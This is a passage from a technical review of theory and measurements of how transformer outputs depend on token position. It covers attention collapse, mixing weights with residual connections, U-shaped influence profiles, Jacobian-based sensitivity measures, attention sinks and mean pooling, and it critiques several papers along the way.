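A real final normalisation could hardly supply the factor $4^L$. For RMSNorm with gains of 1, $\beta_3$ is the root mean square of the final state, which would have to be about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ at 32 layers. Each attention layer adds an average of normalised states, which has a root mean square of at most 1. The same bound holds for what an MLP adds if $\sigma = 1$ and it maps zero to zero. The root mean square can therefore rise by at most 64 over 32 layers. Tiny gains in the final normalisation could also supply the factor, but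 they would shrink $y_n$ by the same amount, so every derivative would be small simply because the output had been scaled down.

The assumption of identical layers matters less. The proof raises one matrix to the power $L$ and uses its eigenvalues to find the limit. This requires the matrix to be diagonalisable, and not every matrix of this kind is. The random walk reaches the same limit without assuming identical layers or diagonalisability, as long as its chance of moving back doesn't shrink too quickly from layer to layer.

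A more basic problem is that the proof starts from an upper bound, and an upper bound that goes to 1 allows any value between 0 and 1. Suppose the normalisations inside the layers do nothing and the MLPs have constant outputs, which is compatible with $\sigma = 1$. The derivative for the first token is then $2^L$ times its share, divided by $4^L$. This goes to 0 like $2^{-L}$, so in this model $y_n$ loses its sensitivity to every token, including the first. The proposition therefore gives the limit of each token's share of the bound, but doesn't determine the limit of the first token's sensitivity.

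### Collapse without residual connections

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a collapse theorem that needs no special constants and lets the attention weights differ from layer to layer. Their model has only attention, with no residual connections, MLPs or normalisation. Each layer replaces a position's state with a weighted average of the states up to that position, multiplied by a value matrix. The state at position $i$ after $L$ layers is then a weighted sum of the transformed input states, with weights given by row $i$ of the product $\Lambda^{(L-1)} \cdots \Lambda^{(0)}$.

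They assume that the query and key matrices have bounded norms and that the products of the value matrices stay bounded at any depth. The attention scores are then bounded too, so softmax gives every available position at least some fixed weight $\varepsilon > 0$ in every layer. Under these assumptions, the weight on the first token goes to 1, and for every later token $j$

$$\big[\Lambda^{(L-1)} \cdots \Lambda^{(0)}\big]_{ij} \le c\,\big(1 - (j-1)\varepsilon\big)^{L-1}$$

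with a constant $c < 1$.

Positions before $j$ can't contain anything from token $j$. Every position from $j$ onwards gives at least $\varepsilon$ of its attention to each of those $j - 1$ earlier positions, which leaves at most $1 - (j-1)\varepsilon$ for positions that might contain something from token $j$. Each layer therefore multiplies the largest weight that token $j$ has at any position by at most this factor.

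The theorem guarantees the limit, but the guaranteed rate is too slow to matter at any practical depth. If the scores in a row can differ by up to 10 and the prompt has 2,048 tokens, the guaranteed $\varepsilon$ is about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, and the bound on the second token's weight would take about 31 million layers to halve. Actual collapse can be far faster. With uniform attention and no residual connections, the first token has 99.99 per cent of the weight after 24 layers.

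Wu and colleagues also prove versions for other attention masks. If each position can see only a fixed number of recent tokens, the weight still collapses onto the first token of the whole prompt, because information from that token can reach later positions over several layers. If the first $K$ tokens can all attend to one another, the weight collapses onto those $K$ tokens, and each keeps a share that doesn't vanish. Earlier experiments had found attention sinks in the same places, which Wu and colleagues take as support for their account. But a sink is a large attention weight within one layer, and the theorem is about a product over many layers. Uniform attention produces the collapse without any sinks, so the theorem does not explain why single heads put most of their attention on the first token.

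A positional encoding that favours recent tokens works against the collapse. One such encoding, ALiBi, lowers each attention score by a slope $m$ times the distance between the two positions. Every route between two positions a distance $x$ apart covers the same total distance, so every route carries the same total penalty, $e^{-mx}$. If the scores don't otherwise differ, the weight on a token at distance $x$ is proportional to the number of routes times the penalty (except near the start of the prompt):

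$$\binom{L-1+x}{x}\, e^{-mx}$$

This is largest near $x = (L-1)/(e^m - 1)$. With 24 layers and a slope of 0.8, the value in their experiments, the peak is about 19 tokens before the end. With a slope of 0.01, it is about 2,300 tokens back, which is beyond the start of a 2,048-token prompt, so the first token gets the most weight. Adding layers also moves the peak back. They derive a similar competition for RoPE, the rotary encoding in most current models, but with a much weaker preference for recent tokens.

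They tested this on small attention-only networks that had to find the label of a matching item among eight. Even when the match was equally likely to be anywhere in the training sequences, deeper networks favoured earlier items more strongly, whatever the positional encoding. A U-shaped pattern, with high accuracy at both ends and low accuracy in the middle, appeared only when the matches in training were always at the start or the end.

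Deep trained models do not collapse onto the first token. Herasimchyk et al. and Chowdhury both credit Wu et al. with identifying this mismatch as an open problem, and both look to the residual connection for an explanation.

### Mixing weights and three drifts

Herasimchyk and colleagues give each layer $t$ a mixing weight $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 1 and use the mixing matrix

$$M^{(t)} = (1 - \lambda_t)\, I + \lambda_t\, \Lambda^{(t)}$$

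The mixing matrix in the bound has this form, with $\lambda_t = 1/(1 + \beta_1^{(t)})$. Setting $\beta_1 = 1$ gives $\lambda_t = 1/2$ in every layer, and the attention-only model has $\lambda_t = 1$. The last row of the product gives each token's share. The MLPs and the score pathway don't directly affect these shares.

Instead of deriving $\lambda_t$ from normalisation constants, they measure it as the model runs. Let $r$ be the length of the residual stream before attention, $a$ the length of attention's update and $s$ the length of their sum. Then

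$$\lambda_t = \frac{s + a - r}{2s}$$

The measured weight $\lambda_t$ is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result between contributors. It averages what attention contributes if it comes first, $a$, with what it adds to the existing stream, $s - r$, and divides by the total, $s$. For a stream of length 10 and an update of length 2, $\lambda_t$ is 0.17 if the two point the same way and 0.11 if they are at right angles. If they point in opposite directions, $\lambda_t$ is 0, although attention has still changed the state and may have passed on a great deal of sensitivity. The weight is a reasonable summary of how much attention adds to the stream, but it doesn't follow from the derivative.

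For a finite number of layers, the shares drift in three ways. The proofs assume that, for every $k$, a later position never gives a larger fraction of its attention to the first $k$ tokens than an earlier position does. A single head that attends to particular words can easily break this condition, but it held almost exactly for the attention patterns in the study, which were averaged over heads and many prompts.

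- Adding a layer shifts the shares towards early tokens. The new layer replaces the last position's shares with an average over the shares of all positions. Every earlier position already has at least as much on the first $k$ tokens, so their total cannot fall.
- Lowering the mixing weights shifts the shares towards recent tokens, because the walk stays at its current position more often.
- A positional encoding that favours recent tokens, such as ALiBi, also shifts the shares towards recent tokens.

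These drifts explain how a profile can have both a primacy peak at the start and a recency peak at the end, but they don't guarantee it. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a counterexample with three tokens in which the last position gives 0.98 of its attention to the second token and the second gives 0.99 to itself. The assumption holds in this example, but when many small steps add up to a total mixing of 2, the three tokens' shares are 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14, so the profile peaks in the middle.

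For this simplified model of many small steps with the same attention throughout, they also prove a condition under which the first and last tokens both have more influence than the average of the tokens between them. Suppose the last of 2,048 positions gives 80 per cent of its attention to the first token, as happens with a strong attention sink, and almost none to itself. The condition then holds for any total mixing below about 9.2. The primacy peak here comes directly from the sink and does not require routes to accumulate slowly through many layers.

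### When the mixing weights add up to infinity

Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that the first token's share goes to 1 as depth goes to infinity if the sum of the mixing weights, $\sum_t \lambda_t$, is infinite. If the sum is finite, the last token keeps a positive share at any depth.

The second case follows from the triangular form of the matrices. The walk can't return to the last position after leaving it, so the last token's share is the probability of never leaving. This is at least the product of all the factors $1 - \lambda_t$ (slightly more, because the position also attends to itself). Two schedules show the difference:

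| Mixing weight in layer $t$ | Sum over all layers | Last token's share after 24 layers (at least) | After 80 layers (at least) | Lower bound at infinite depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(t+1)$ | infinite | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0 |
| $1/(t+1)^2$ | about 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.5 |

A residual connection is therefore not enough to prevent collapse. If the mixing weight is fixed at any value above zero, the weights have an infinite sum over depth, and the output eventually depends only on the first token. Even weights that shrink with depth may not shrink fast enough. Suppose every attention update has the same length and is at right angles to the stream. The stream's length then grows in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, and the measured $\lambda_t$ falls roughly like $1/(2\sqrt{t})$. These weights still have an infinite sum, so the model collapses. The untrained vision transformers that Alekseev studied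 are close to this case, since the mean squared entry of their states rose in proportion to depth.

Measurements of a finite model can't determine which case applies, because the theorem concerns the sum of the mixing weights over infinitely many layers. A model with 80 layers has only 80 mixing weights, so their sum is always finite. The model would collapse if it were extended with layers that all have a mixing weight of 0.01, but not if the weight halved with each new layer. Both extensions are consistent with every possible measurement of the original 80 layers. Herasimchyk and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the weights in real models have a finite sum.

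The theorem also needs assumptions that real models may not meet. The states must stay bounded, so value matrices that stretch vectors must become rarer or weaker with depth, or occur only where the mixing weights are small. Every attention weight must again be at least $\varepsilon$. The upper bound on token $j$'s share is $\exp(-(j-1)\varepsilon \sum_t \lambda_t)$. With the earlier value of $\varepsilon$ and a total mixing of 10, this bound is above 0.999 even for the last of 2,048 tokens. For models of realistic depth, the useful result is the lower bound on the last token's share, which is 0.08 after 24 layers and about 0.0002 after 80 if $\lambda_t = 0.1$ in every layer.

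The answer to the open problem is therefore that real models have finitely many layers, and those layers mix tokens less than the attention-only theorem assumes. Explaining why an 80-layer model has not collapsed doesn't require distinguishing finite sums from infinite ones.

### A closed form for an untrained model

Herasimchyk and colleagues take their mixing weights from trained models. Chowdhury objects that this leaves it unclear how much of the resulting profile comes from the architecture and how much from training. Chowdhury's own theory is for untrained models and assumes uniform attention and the same mixing weight $\lambda$ in every layer.

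Under these assumptions the shares have an exact formula, which becomes simple when the prompt is long. Let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt, so that $x = 0.5$ is the middle. Without residual connections, $L$ layers spread the shares with density

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{(L-1)!} \left( \ln \frac{1}{x} \right)^{L-1}$$

This formula follows from the random walk. Each attention step multiplies the walk's position by a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The negative logarithm of such a number has an exponential distribution, so the sum of $L$ of them has a gamma distribution, and converting back to $x$ gives the formula. The density is flat with one layer, but with two or more it rises without limit towards the start of the prompt and falls to zero at the end.

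With residual connections, the number of attention steps is random, because the walk takes a step with probability $\lambda$ in each layer and otherwise stays where it is. Averaging over the number of steps $r$ gives

$$\rho(x) = (1-\lambda)^L\, \delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{L} \binom{L}{r} (1-\lambda)^{L-r} \lambda^r\, \frac{1}{(r-1)!} \left( \ln \frac{1}{x} \right)^{r-1}$$

The first term is a spike at the last token, which comes from walks that never take an attention step. Chowdhury concludes that a transformer has a U-shaped profile before any training, with a primacy peak from the causal mask and a recency peak from the residual connection. RoPE doesn't change this, because it only rotates the queries and keys, and rotating random vectors with no preferred direction doesn't change the distribution of their scores.

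### Testing the factorial trough

Chowdhury describes the region between the two peaks as a "dead zone" of order $1/(L-1)!$, which is about $4 \times 10^{-23}$ for 24 layers. But that factorial is the prefactor of the formula without residual connections. With residual connections and $\lambda = 1/2$, the formula gives a density of about $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ at mid-sequence, $3 \times 10^{18}$ times as large.

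The difference comes from walks that take only a few attention steps. Without residual connections, every walk takes 24 steps and almost certainly ends near the start. When $\lambda = 1/2$, walks that end in the middle most often take four steps. Such walks are rare in a 24-layer model, but much less rare than the factorial implies.

Spread over 2,048 tokens, the mid-sequence density comes to about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ per token. The last token's residual term is $2^{-24}$, which is also about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. With this mixing weight, the last token therefore has no advantage over one in the middle. Chowdhury describes the residual term as being of order 1, but it shrinks exponentially with depth for any fixed $\lambda$. Its size depends heavily on the mixing weight, as these shares for 24 layers and 2,048 tokens show:

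| Mixing weight | First token | Token 1,024 | Token 2,047 | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.024 | $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.080 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | $6.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.0047 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | $5.7 \times 10^{-8}$ | $7.0 \times 10^{-10}$ | $6.0 \times 10^{-8}$ |

At 0.1 the profile has two clear peaks, with the higher one at the last token. At 0.5 almost everything is on the first token. An untrained model can therefore have a U-shaped profile, but the causal mask and the residual connection alone don't determine the height of its right-hand side.

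The value and output matrices affect the mixing weight, just as they affected the shares of the bound. A gain of $g$ gives $\lambda = g/(1+g)$, so a larger gain lowers the last token's share. Chowdhury treats the gain as a constant that scales the whole curve without changing its shape, which can't be right if the gain also sets the mixing weight. In practice $\lambda$ is a fitted parameter. Like the bound, the formula also leaves out the directions of the contributions it adds up.

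Chowdhury also concludes from the factorial that positions in the dead zone learn factorially more slowly than those at the ends. This relies on the same mistake about the size of the trough, and it treats each position as having its own learning rate. A transformer uses the same weight matrices at every position, so what it learns from tokens near the ends changes how it processes tokens in the middle.

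The curve is lowest at the second-to-last token, not in the middle. Every term in the sum falls or stays level as $x$ increases, so the shares decline until that token and then jump at the last one. Herasimchyk and colleagues reach the same conclusion for uniform attention and describe the right-hand side as a single token wide.

A recency peak one token wide can't explain why a model would favour the last few sentences of a prompt, so something other than the residual connection must widen it. Barbero and colleagues attribute the preference for recent tokens to training, since nearby text is usually the most useful for predicting the next word. ALiBi can widen the peak without any learned attention. Herasimchyk and colleagues obtained broad profiles, often with peaks at both ends, when only ALiBi's fixed slopes and the causal mask determined attention, although they used mixing weights from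 trained models. RoPE doesn't widen the peak before training, so in a model that uses it, a broad preference for recent text has to develop as the queries and keys are trained.

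## What do measured sensitivities show in real models?

The shares in a mixing matrix are predictions about sensitivity. Researchers can check them in any model with available weights by computing the derivative itself, without frozen attention, normalisation constants or Lipschitz bounds. They still have to choose what to differentiate and how to reduce the result to one number. Their choices differ, so few of their figures can be compared directly.

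### Computing the derivative

During a forward pass, software such as PyTorch records each elementary operation, each of which has a known derivative. Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule through this record, including the softmax and normalisation layers. The resulting derivatives are exact apart from rounding.

The usual method is to choose a vector $u$ with $d$ entries and run a single backward pass, which returns the vector-Jacobian product $u^\top J_i$ for every input position $i$. If $u$ has length one, the length of this product is the maximum rate at which a small change to token $i$ can move $y_n$ along $u$. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses this length as its influence score because computing the full block $J_i$ takes $d$ backward passes, one for each row.

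Those $d$ passes produce the blocks for all $n$ positions. For 2,048 tokens in Qwen2-0.5B, this takes 896 passes and produces 1.6 billion numbers, or 6.6 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. A longer prompt needs no extra passes, but each pass takes longer, with the time per layer growing roughly in proportion to $nd^2 + n^2d$. Each pass of forward differentiation gives $J_i e$ for one nudge $e$ at one position, so computing all the blocks that way would take $nd$ passes, or 1.8 million.

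Random projections make the Frobenius norm much cheaper. If each entry of $u$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|u^\top J_i\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(J_i J_i^\top) = \|J_i\|_F^2$$

For the earlier matrix $J$ with rows $(3, -3)$ and $(4, -4)$, the probe $(1, 1)$ gives $(7, -7)$, with squared length 98, and the probe $(1, -1)$ gives $(-1, 1)$, with squared length 2. Their average is 50, the correct squared norm, but either estimate alone is far off. With 100 probes, the standard error of the squared norm is at most about 14 per cent, and the same probes can be used for all positions.

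The operator norm has no such shortcut. Power iteration finds the direction that $J_i$ stretches most by alternately multiplying a vector by $J_i$ and $J_i^\top$. It has to run separately at each position, so for a long prompt, forming the full blocks can take less compute.

The Jacobian of the logits takes little extra computation. The logits are a fixed matrix $W$ times $y_n$, so their Jacobian blocks are $WJ_i$ and also take $d$ passes. Chowdhury gives the number of passes as one per vocabulary item, which for Qwen2-0.5B would be about 152,000 instead of 896.

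Other researchers reduce the size of the computation. *Chaos in reason* (2026) computes Jacobians for one sub-block of the network at a time, because the Jacobian of a whole sequence would not fit in memory. *Analyzing Spectral Information of Transformers* (Vo and Tong, 2025) limits sequences to 100 tokens.

### The choice of norm and scale

The Frobenius norm of a block is between 1 and $\sqrt{d}$ times its operator norm, depending on how many directions the block stretches strongly. This ratio can vary with input position, so the two norms can give differently shaped influence profiles (influence on the final position, plotted against input position).

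Vo and Tong measured operator norms for the attention and MLP branches of GPT-2, without the residual connection and only for the last token. The norms were typically between 15 and 45 in layers 2 to 10, and higher in the first and last layers. If all 24 branches had a norm of 15, the product of the one-layer bounds would be $16^{24}$, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$, compared with $1.7 \times 10^7$ when every constant is 1. Using measured constants therefore makes the worst-case bound even looser.

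They also report that the ratio of the second singular value to the first (the stretch factors of the two most stretched directions) is higher for attention than for MLPs. By that definition, a higher ratio means that attention's effect is less concentrated in a single direction, but they conclude that attention concentrates its effect in fewer directions.

Sensitivities also depend on how the embeddings are scaled. Gemma models multiply each embedding by $\sqrt{d}$ before the first layer, so in Gemma 7B, differentiating before this step instead of after it makes every sensitivity about 55 times as large. The relative sensitivities of the tokens don't change, because the factor is the same for all of them.

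Multiplying each token's sensitivity by the length of its embedding can change the ranking. Suppose two tokens both have a sensitivity of 10, but their embeddings have lengths 0.6 and 1.2. A 1 per cent change in the embedding moves the output by up to 0.06 for the first and 0.12 for the second. The raw derivative also tends to be larger for tokens with short embeddings, because the first normalisation layer divides by the state's size. Averaging over many texts mostly removes this effect, unless the same token always occupies a position, as a start marker does. Chowdhury uses raw derivatives, as do Herasimchyk and colleagues.

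### Hidden state or output probabilities

A large change in $y_n$ can leave the prediction unchanged, so some researchers differentiate a quantity closer to the prediction. Liu and colleagues let the user choose the direction $u$. If $u$ is the row of $W$ for a particular word, the score is the sensitivity of that word's logit, and the most influential token depends on which word is chosen. In an example with LLaMA-3.2 1B, the logit for "liberal" was most sensitive to "Columbia", and the logit for "conservative" to "the South".

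Mudarisov and colleagues define a score for the whole distribution. Let $p$ be the vector of predicted probabilities and $H_i$ the Jacobian block from token $i$'s state to the logits. (Their definition works at any layer, and at the input it gives a score for the input tokens.) The Fisher-weighted score is

$$\kappa_i = \mathrm{tr}\big(H_i^\top F H_i\big), \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top$$

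$F$ is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax, which describes how quickly the predicted distribution changes with the logits. If the token's state moves a small distance $\varepsilon$ in a random direction, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) is on average about $\varepsilon^2 \kappa_i / 2d$. Adding the same amount to every logit contributes nothing, because $F$ maps that shift to zero.

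Fisher weighting can reverse the ranking of two tokens. Suppose there are three possible next words with probabilities 0.4995, 0.4995 and 0.001. Token A affects only the third logit, at a rate of 10, and token B affects only the first, at a rate of 1. A's score is ten times B's under both the Frobenius and operator norms. The Fisher-weighted scores are 0.10 for A and 0.25 for B, because A affects only the logit of a very unlikely word.

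Mudarisov and colleagues estimate these scores without building any large matrix. They send a random probe forwards through the Jacobian, multiply the result by $F$, which takes only a few vector operations, and send it back. A simpler method also gives the score for every position. It samples a next token from the model's own prediction and takes the gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to each input token state. The expected squared length of the gradient at position $i$ is exactly $\kappa_i$, so averaging over many samples estimates it.

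One test, run on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, ranked tokens within a layer and dropped the updates of the lowest-ranked 5 to 30 per cent. Choosing tokens by $\kappa$ did far less damage than choosing them at random. It was only modestly better than using attention weights or the unweighted Jacobian, so these simpler measures already contained most of the useful signal in this test.

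### Swapping one word in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues tested their account of attention sinks by changing one word in a prompt, rather than by computing a derivative. In Gemma 7B, replacing "greatest" with "best" changed the states at other positions much more when the prompt lacked the beginning-of-sequence token. They interpreted this as evidence that sinks limit how much information mixes between positions.

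A word swap is a finite change, so it is only a stand-in for the derivative. If $a$ and $b$ are the embeddings of the two words, the output moves by

$$y_n(b) - y_n(a) = \left( \int_0^1 J\big(a + s(b-a)\big)\, ds \right)(b - a)$$

The test averages the Jacobian over a line between two words and measures its effect along one direction of a 3,072-dimensional space. That direction corresponds to a real change of text. But the published result is two plots, without numbers, for one word swap in one prompt, so it does not show how large the effect usually is.

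In the small model whose loss rose to 7.56 without this token, the share of heads with a sink also fell from 91 per cent to 0.05 per cent. Removing the token from Gemma may also remove the sink and disrupt the model in other ways, and either change could cause the extra movement.

If sinks limit mixing, larger models should need more of them. Barbero and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 by measuring the share of heads that gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average, using the first 64 tokens of 170 texts. The share was 46 per cent in the 8B model, 73 per cent in the 70B model and 78 per cent in the 405B model. They also trained their own models of about 120 million parameters. Sinks were almost absent with a training context of 128 tokens and much more common with longer contexts, although the validation losses were similar.

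Both trends fit the account, but neither is a measurement of mixing. One of the paper's examples suggests another explanation for the trend with size. A first-layer head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-sequence token. That token's value vector is so short that the head adds almost nothing when it attends there. A head with a rare trigger therefore looks like a sink on most text. If larger models have more specialised heads, they would have more sinks even without a need to limit mixing.

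### Qwen2-0.5B before and after training

Chowdhury measured sensitivity in the 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B on 2,048-token prompts. With random weights, the measured profile had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the theory for untrained models and a Wasserstein distance of 0.02 from it. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the prompt's length. Removing the rotary positional encoding barely changed the profile, and the rank correlation was again 0.99. Untrained GPT-2 Small and Medium had the same general shape.

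The rank correlation is a weak test of the theory. The predicted curve falls from the first token to the second-to-last and then jumps, and its rank correlation with any other curve that does the same is close to 1, however deep the trough. The ratio of the highest point to the lowest is more informative. It was about $10^2$ in the measured profile, while the theory predicts about 800 with a mixing weight of 0.1 and about $10^9$ with a weight of 0.5. The measurement is therefore broadly consistent with weak mixing and rules out the "factorial" dead zone, which would require a ratio of about $10^{22}$.

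Chowdhury also measured the pretrained Qwen2-0.5B, averaging over 200 sequences from Natural Questions. Sensitivity was still high at both ends of the prompt and low in the middle, and the ratio had risen to about $10^3$. The peak at the end had widened from one token to the last 10 to 15 per cent of the prompt. Chowdhury suggests that the model learned this wider peak to process the question, but the sequences were documents cut off at 2,048 tokens, so a general bias towards nearby text is a simpler explanation.

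The trained model's profile also had sharp spikes. To find out what caused them, Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents with no separator token between them. Spikes appeared at the joins in the trained model but not in the untrained one, which is good evidence that the trained model had learned to respond to changes of content.

Like the 100-step training run, all these profiles use the gradient of the sum of all the logits in place of the Jacobian norm. This is equivalent to using one fixed probe, the vector of ones. Before training, the rows of $W$ are random, so their sum is a random direction in the space of $y_n$ and a reasonable probe. After training, that direction is no longer random. The sum of the logits is also a poor guide to the prediction, because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax output. The growth of the ratio from $10^2$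 to $10^3$ could partly reflect the probe, and repeating the measurement with random probes or the Fisher-weighted score would show whether it does.

### Predicted and measured profiles in ten trained models

Herasimchyk and colleagues have the broadest set of measurements, comparing their theory with ten trained models on three collections of text, for 30 settings in total. The models ranged from SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters to BLOOM with 176 billion, and each prompt had 256 tokens. They measured influence as the length of the gradient of the predicted token's probability with respect to each input embedding. They averaged this over prompts (1,000 for the main collection, FineWeb-Edu) and rescaled the result to sum to 1.

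The mean Wasserstein distance between predicted and measured profiles was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory of Wu and colleagues and 0.60 when every mixing weight was 1/2. In a 256-token prompt, these distances correspond to moving the influence by an average of about 23, 158 and 153 positions, respectively.

The attention-only theory is a weak baseline. It puts almost all influence on the first token, so its distance from any profile is close to that profile's average position. The 0.62 therefore mostly shows that the measured influence lies, on average, 62 per cent of the way through the prompt. A flat profile has its average at 50 per cent, so its mean distance from the measurements would be at least about 0.12. Comparison with a flat profile would be a harder test of Herasimchyk and colleagues' theory, but they do not report it.

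For models with RoPE, the theory uses mixing weights from the trained models, along with attention weights, values and output matrices measured on the same kind of text and averaged over prompts. Agreement for these models shows that combining the layers' average behaviour predicts the profile well, but not that the architecture alone produces it.

The result also depends on how the mixing weight is defined. On FineWeb-Edu, replacing the Shapley-based weight with the simpler ratio of attention's length to the combined lengths of attention and the stream raised the mean distance from 0.10 to 0.24. The simpler ratio was better for three of the five ALiBi models and worse for all five RoPE models.

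To check that the results did not depend on gradients, they set one embedding at a time to zero and measured the change in the logit of the originally predicted token. They did this for all ten models, but only on FineWeb-Edu. The distances for some of the models were:

| Model | Theory and gradient | Theory and blank-out | Gradient and blank-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-30B | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
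| Falcon-RW-7B | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| BLOOM-176B | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The gradient and blank-out measures of influence give fairly similar average profiles, even though the first uses a tiny change to the embedding and the second deletes it. The remaining difference between them limits how precisely they can test a theory. For Falcon, the theory is closer to the gradient profile than the blank-out profile is, so the theory's distance of 0.03 from the gradient profile is little evidence of how well it predicts influence in general. The theory's worst fits are to the blank-out profiles of the two largest models.

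With 2,048 tokens of Wikipedia text, the theory's distances were between 0.04 and 0.16, and the profiles still had peaks at both ends. For the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, fixed mixing weights of 1/2 did almost as well as measured weights, with a distance of 0.15 compared with 0.14. Measuring the weights helped much more in the deeper models, where fixed mixing shifts more of the influence towards the first token.

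Herasimchyk and colleagues also changed the mixing directly, which is a stronger test than comparing profiles. In six models, they multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 and predicted how the influence of the first 26 and last 26 tokens would change. All 24 predictions had the right sign, and 20 of the measured changes were clearly different from zero. The predicted sizes were less accurate. In the smaller BLOOM model, they predicted that weakening attention would raise the last 26 tokens' share of influence by 8.4 percentage points, but it rose by 2.3. They attribute the error to keeping the original attention patterns in the prediction, whereas in the real model a change in one layer alters attention in later ones.

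### Profiles layer by layer

A profile for input tokens does not show where in the network a preference for certain positions arises. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measured this preference at every layer of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. They used layer conductance, which scales the input up from zero to its actual value and adds up how much the resulting changes in each position's state at a given layer contribute to the predicted token's logit. They slid a ten-word window along each text so that every word they counted appeared once in each of the ten positions, which prevents differences between words from looking like differences between positions.

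In early layers, the last two positions had about 0.3 to 0.4 of the total sensitivity, compared with 0.2 if it were spread equally across positions. Their share rose with depth until the last position had almost all of the sensitivity. The first two positions had more than 0.25 in the early layers of Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, and less in later layers.

This trend must end with all the conductance at the last position, because the output prediction depends only on that position's final state. With each layer, other positions also have fewer chances left to pass on information. By the late layers, the last position's state may contain a great deal of information from earlier words, so its high share there is not evidence that those words have little effect on the prediction. The early-layer profiles are more informative about which words matter.

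The profiles were nearly identical across eight texts and a version with scrambled words, with correlations above 0.99. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that the profiles reflect the model and not the content. The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because each profile has only ten points and one large peak, and two such profiles correlate strongly even if their smaller features differ. The profiles did depend on word type. Function words such as "the" and "of" had more of their influence at the end of the window, while content words had more at the start.

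### What an average over a corpus hides

If each of 1,000 prompts has one decisive token at a random position, every profile is a spike, but the average is nearly flat. Chowdhury placed the joins between documents at the same positions in every sequence so that averaging would not remove the spikes. In ordinary text, names, dates and paragraph breaks fall at different positions, so averaging mostly removes their effects.

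Herasimchyk and colleagues average the gradients before rescaling them, so prompts with large gradients dominate the average. If the model is choosing between two words, the gradient of a word's probability $P$ contains the factor $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.001 when $P = 0.999$. If the logits are equally sensitive, a prompt with even odds therefore counts about 250 times as much as one with $P = 0.999$. Rescaling each prompt's profile first would give every prompt the same weight and could produce a different average.

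Averaging Jacobians loses more information than averaging their norms. If a block is $5I$ in half of all prompts and $-5I$ in the other half, the average norm is 5 but the average block is zero. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in an Anthropic tool that averages Jacobians over prompts and positions to translate intermediate states into words. They compared individual and average Jacobians in four open models, including Qwen3-14B, and found that an average need not resemble any of the matrices in it. The average favours directions in which a nudge has a large effect that stays the same in every context. A direction whose effect depends on the prompt can disappear from the average even if its effect is large in every prompt.

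Which earlier tokens influence a prediction can depend on the content of the prompt, even when the model and the form of the input stay the same. Liu and colleagues gave LLaMA-3.2 1B two prompts, each a series of two-digit numbers to continue, and measured which earlier numbers affected the length of $y_n$, which controls how confident the prediction is. In a series from a chaotic system with recurring patterns, the influential numbers were in earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one. In a random walk, which has no such patterns, the later numbers had more influence.

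## Does averaging all positions preserve more than reading the last one?

Search engines compare documents by their embeddings, one vector per document. A decoder-only transformer produces a final state for every token, so it needs a readout, a rule that turns these states into one vector. The simplest readouts are the last state, $y_n$, and the average of all the final states, $\bar{y}$, known as mean pooling. Ding and colleagues used the sensitivity bounds to argue for mean pooling, so their work tests how well the bounds can support a design choice.

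### What the theorem compares

With attention frozen, the sensitivity of $y_n$ to input token $i$ is at most $K_L A_{ni}$, where $A$ is the product of the mixing matrices. For the average, Ding and colleagues prove that

$$ \left\| \frac{\partial \bar{y}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\| \le \frac{K_L}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ji}$$

The proof for $y_n$ works for any final position $j$, so it also applies to the average over positions, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives.

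The mean-pooling bound sums a whole column of $A$, while the last-token bound depends on a single entry, which can shrink quickly with depth. Ding and colleagues conclude that mean pooling "provably mitigates over-squashing of early tokens".

The algebra is correct, but this conclusion is too strong. Every row of $A$ sums to 1, so the last-token bounds add up to $K_L$ across the input tokens. The mean-pooling bounds also add up to $K_L$, since the $n$ rows together sum to $n$ and the formula divides by $n$. Averaging redistributes the bound among tokens without raising the total. In the example with three tokens and two layers, the shares change from 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44 to 0.59, 0.27 and 0.15. The first token gains the most because it can affect all three final states, while the last token can affect only one.

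Averaging changes the shares exactly as an extra layer would if its last position attended equally to every token and had no residual connection. But extra layers drive the shares towards the first token. To show that the last-token bound decays, Ding and colleagues cite the infinite-depth limit, in which $A$ has ones in its first column and zeros everywhere else. In that limit, the column sum is also zero for every token but the first. With 24 layers in the three-token example, averaging instead of reading the last state roughly halves the second token's share, from 0.0019 to 0.0010.

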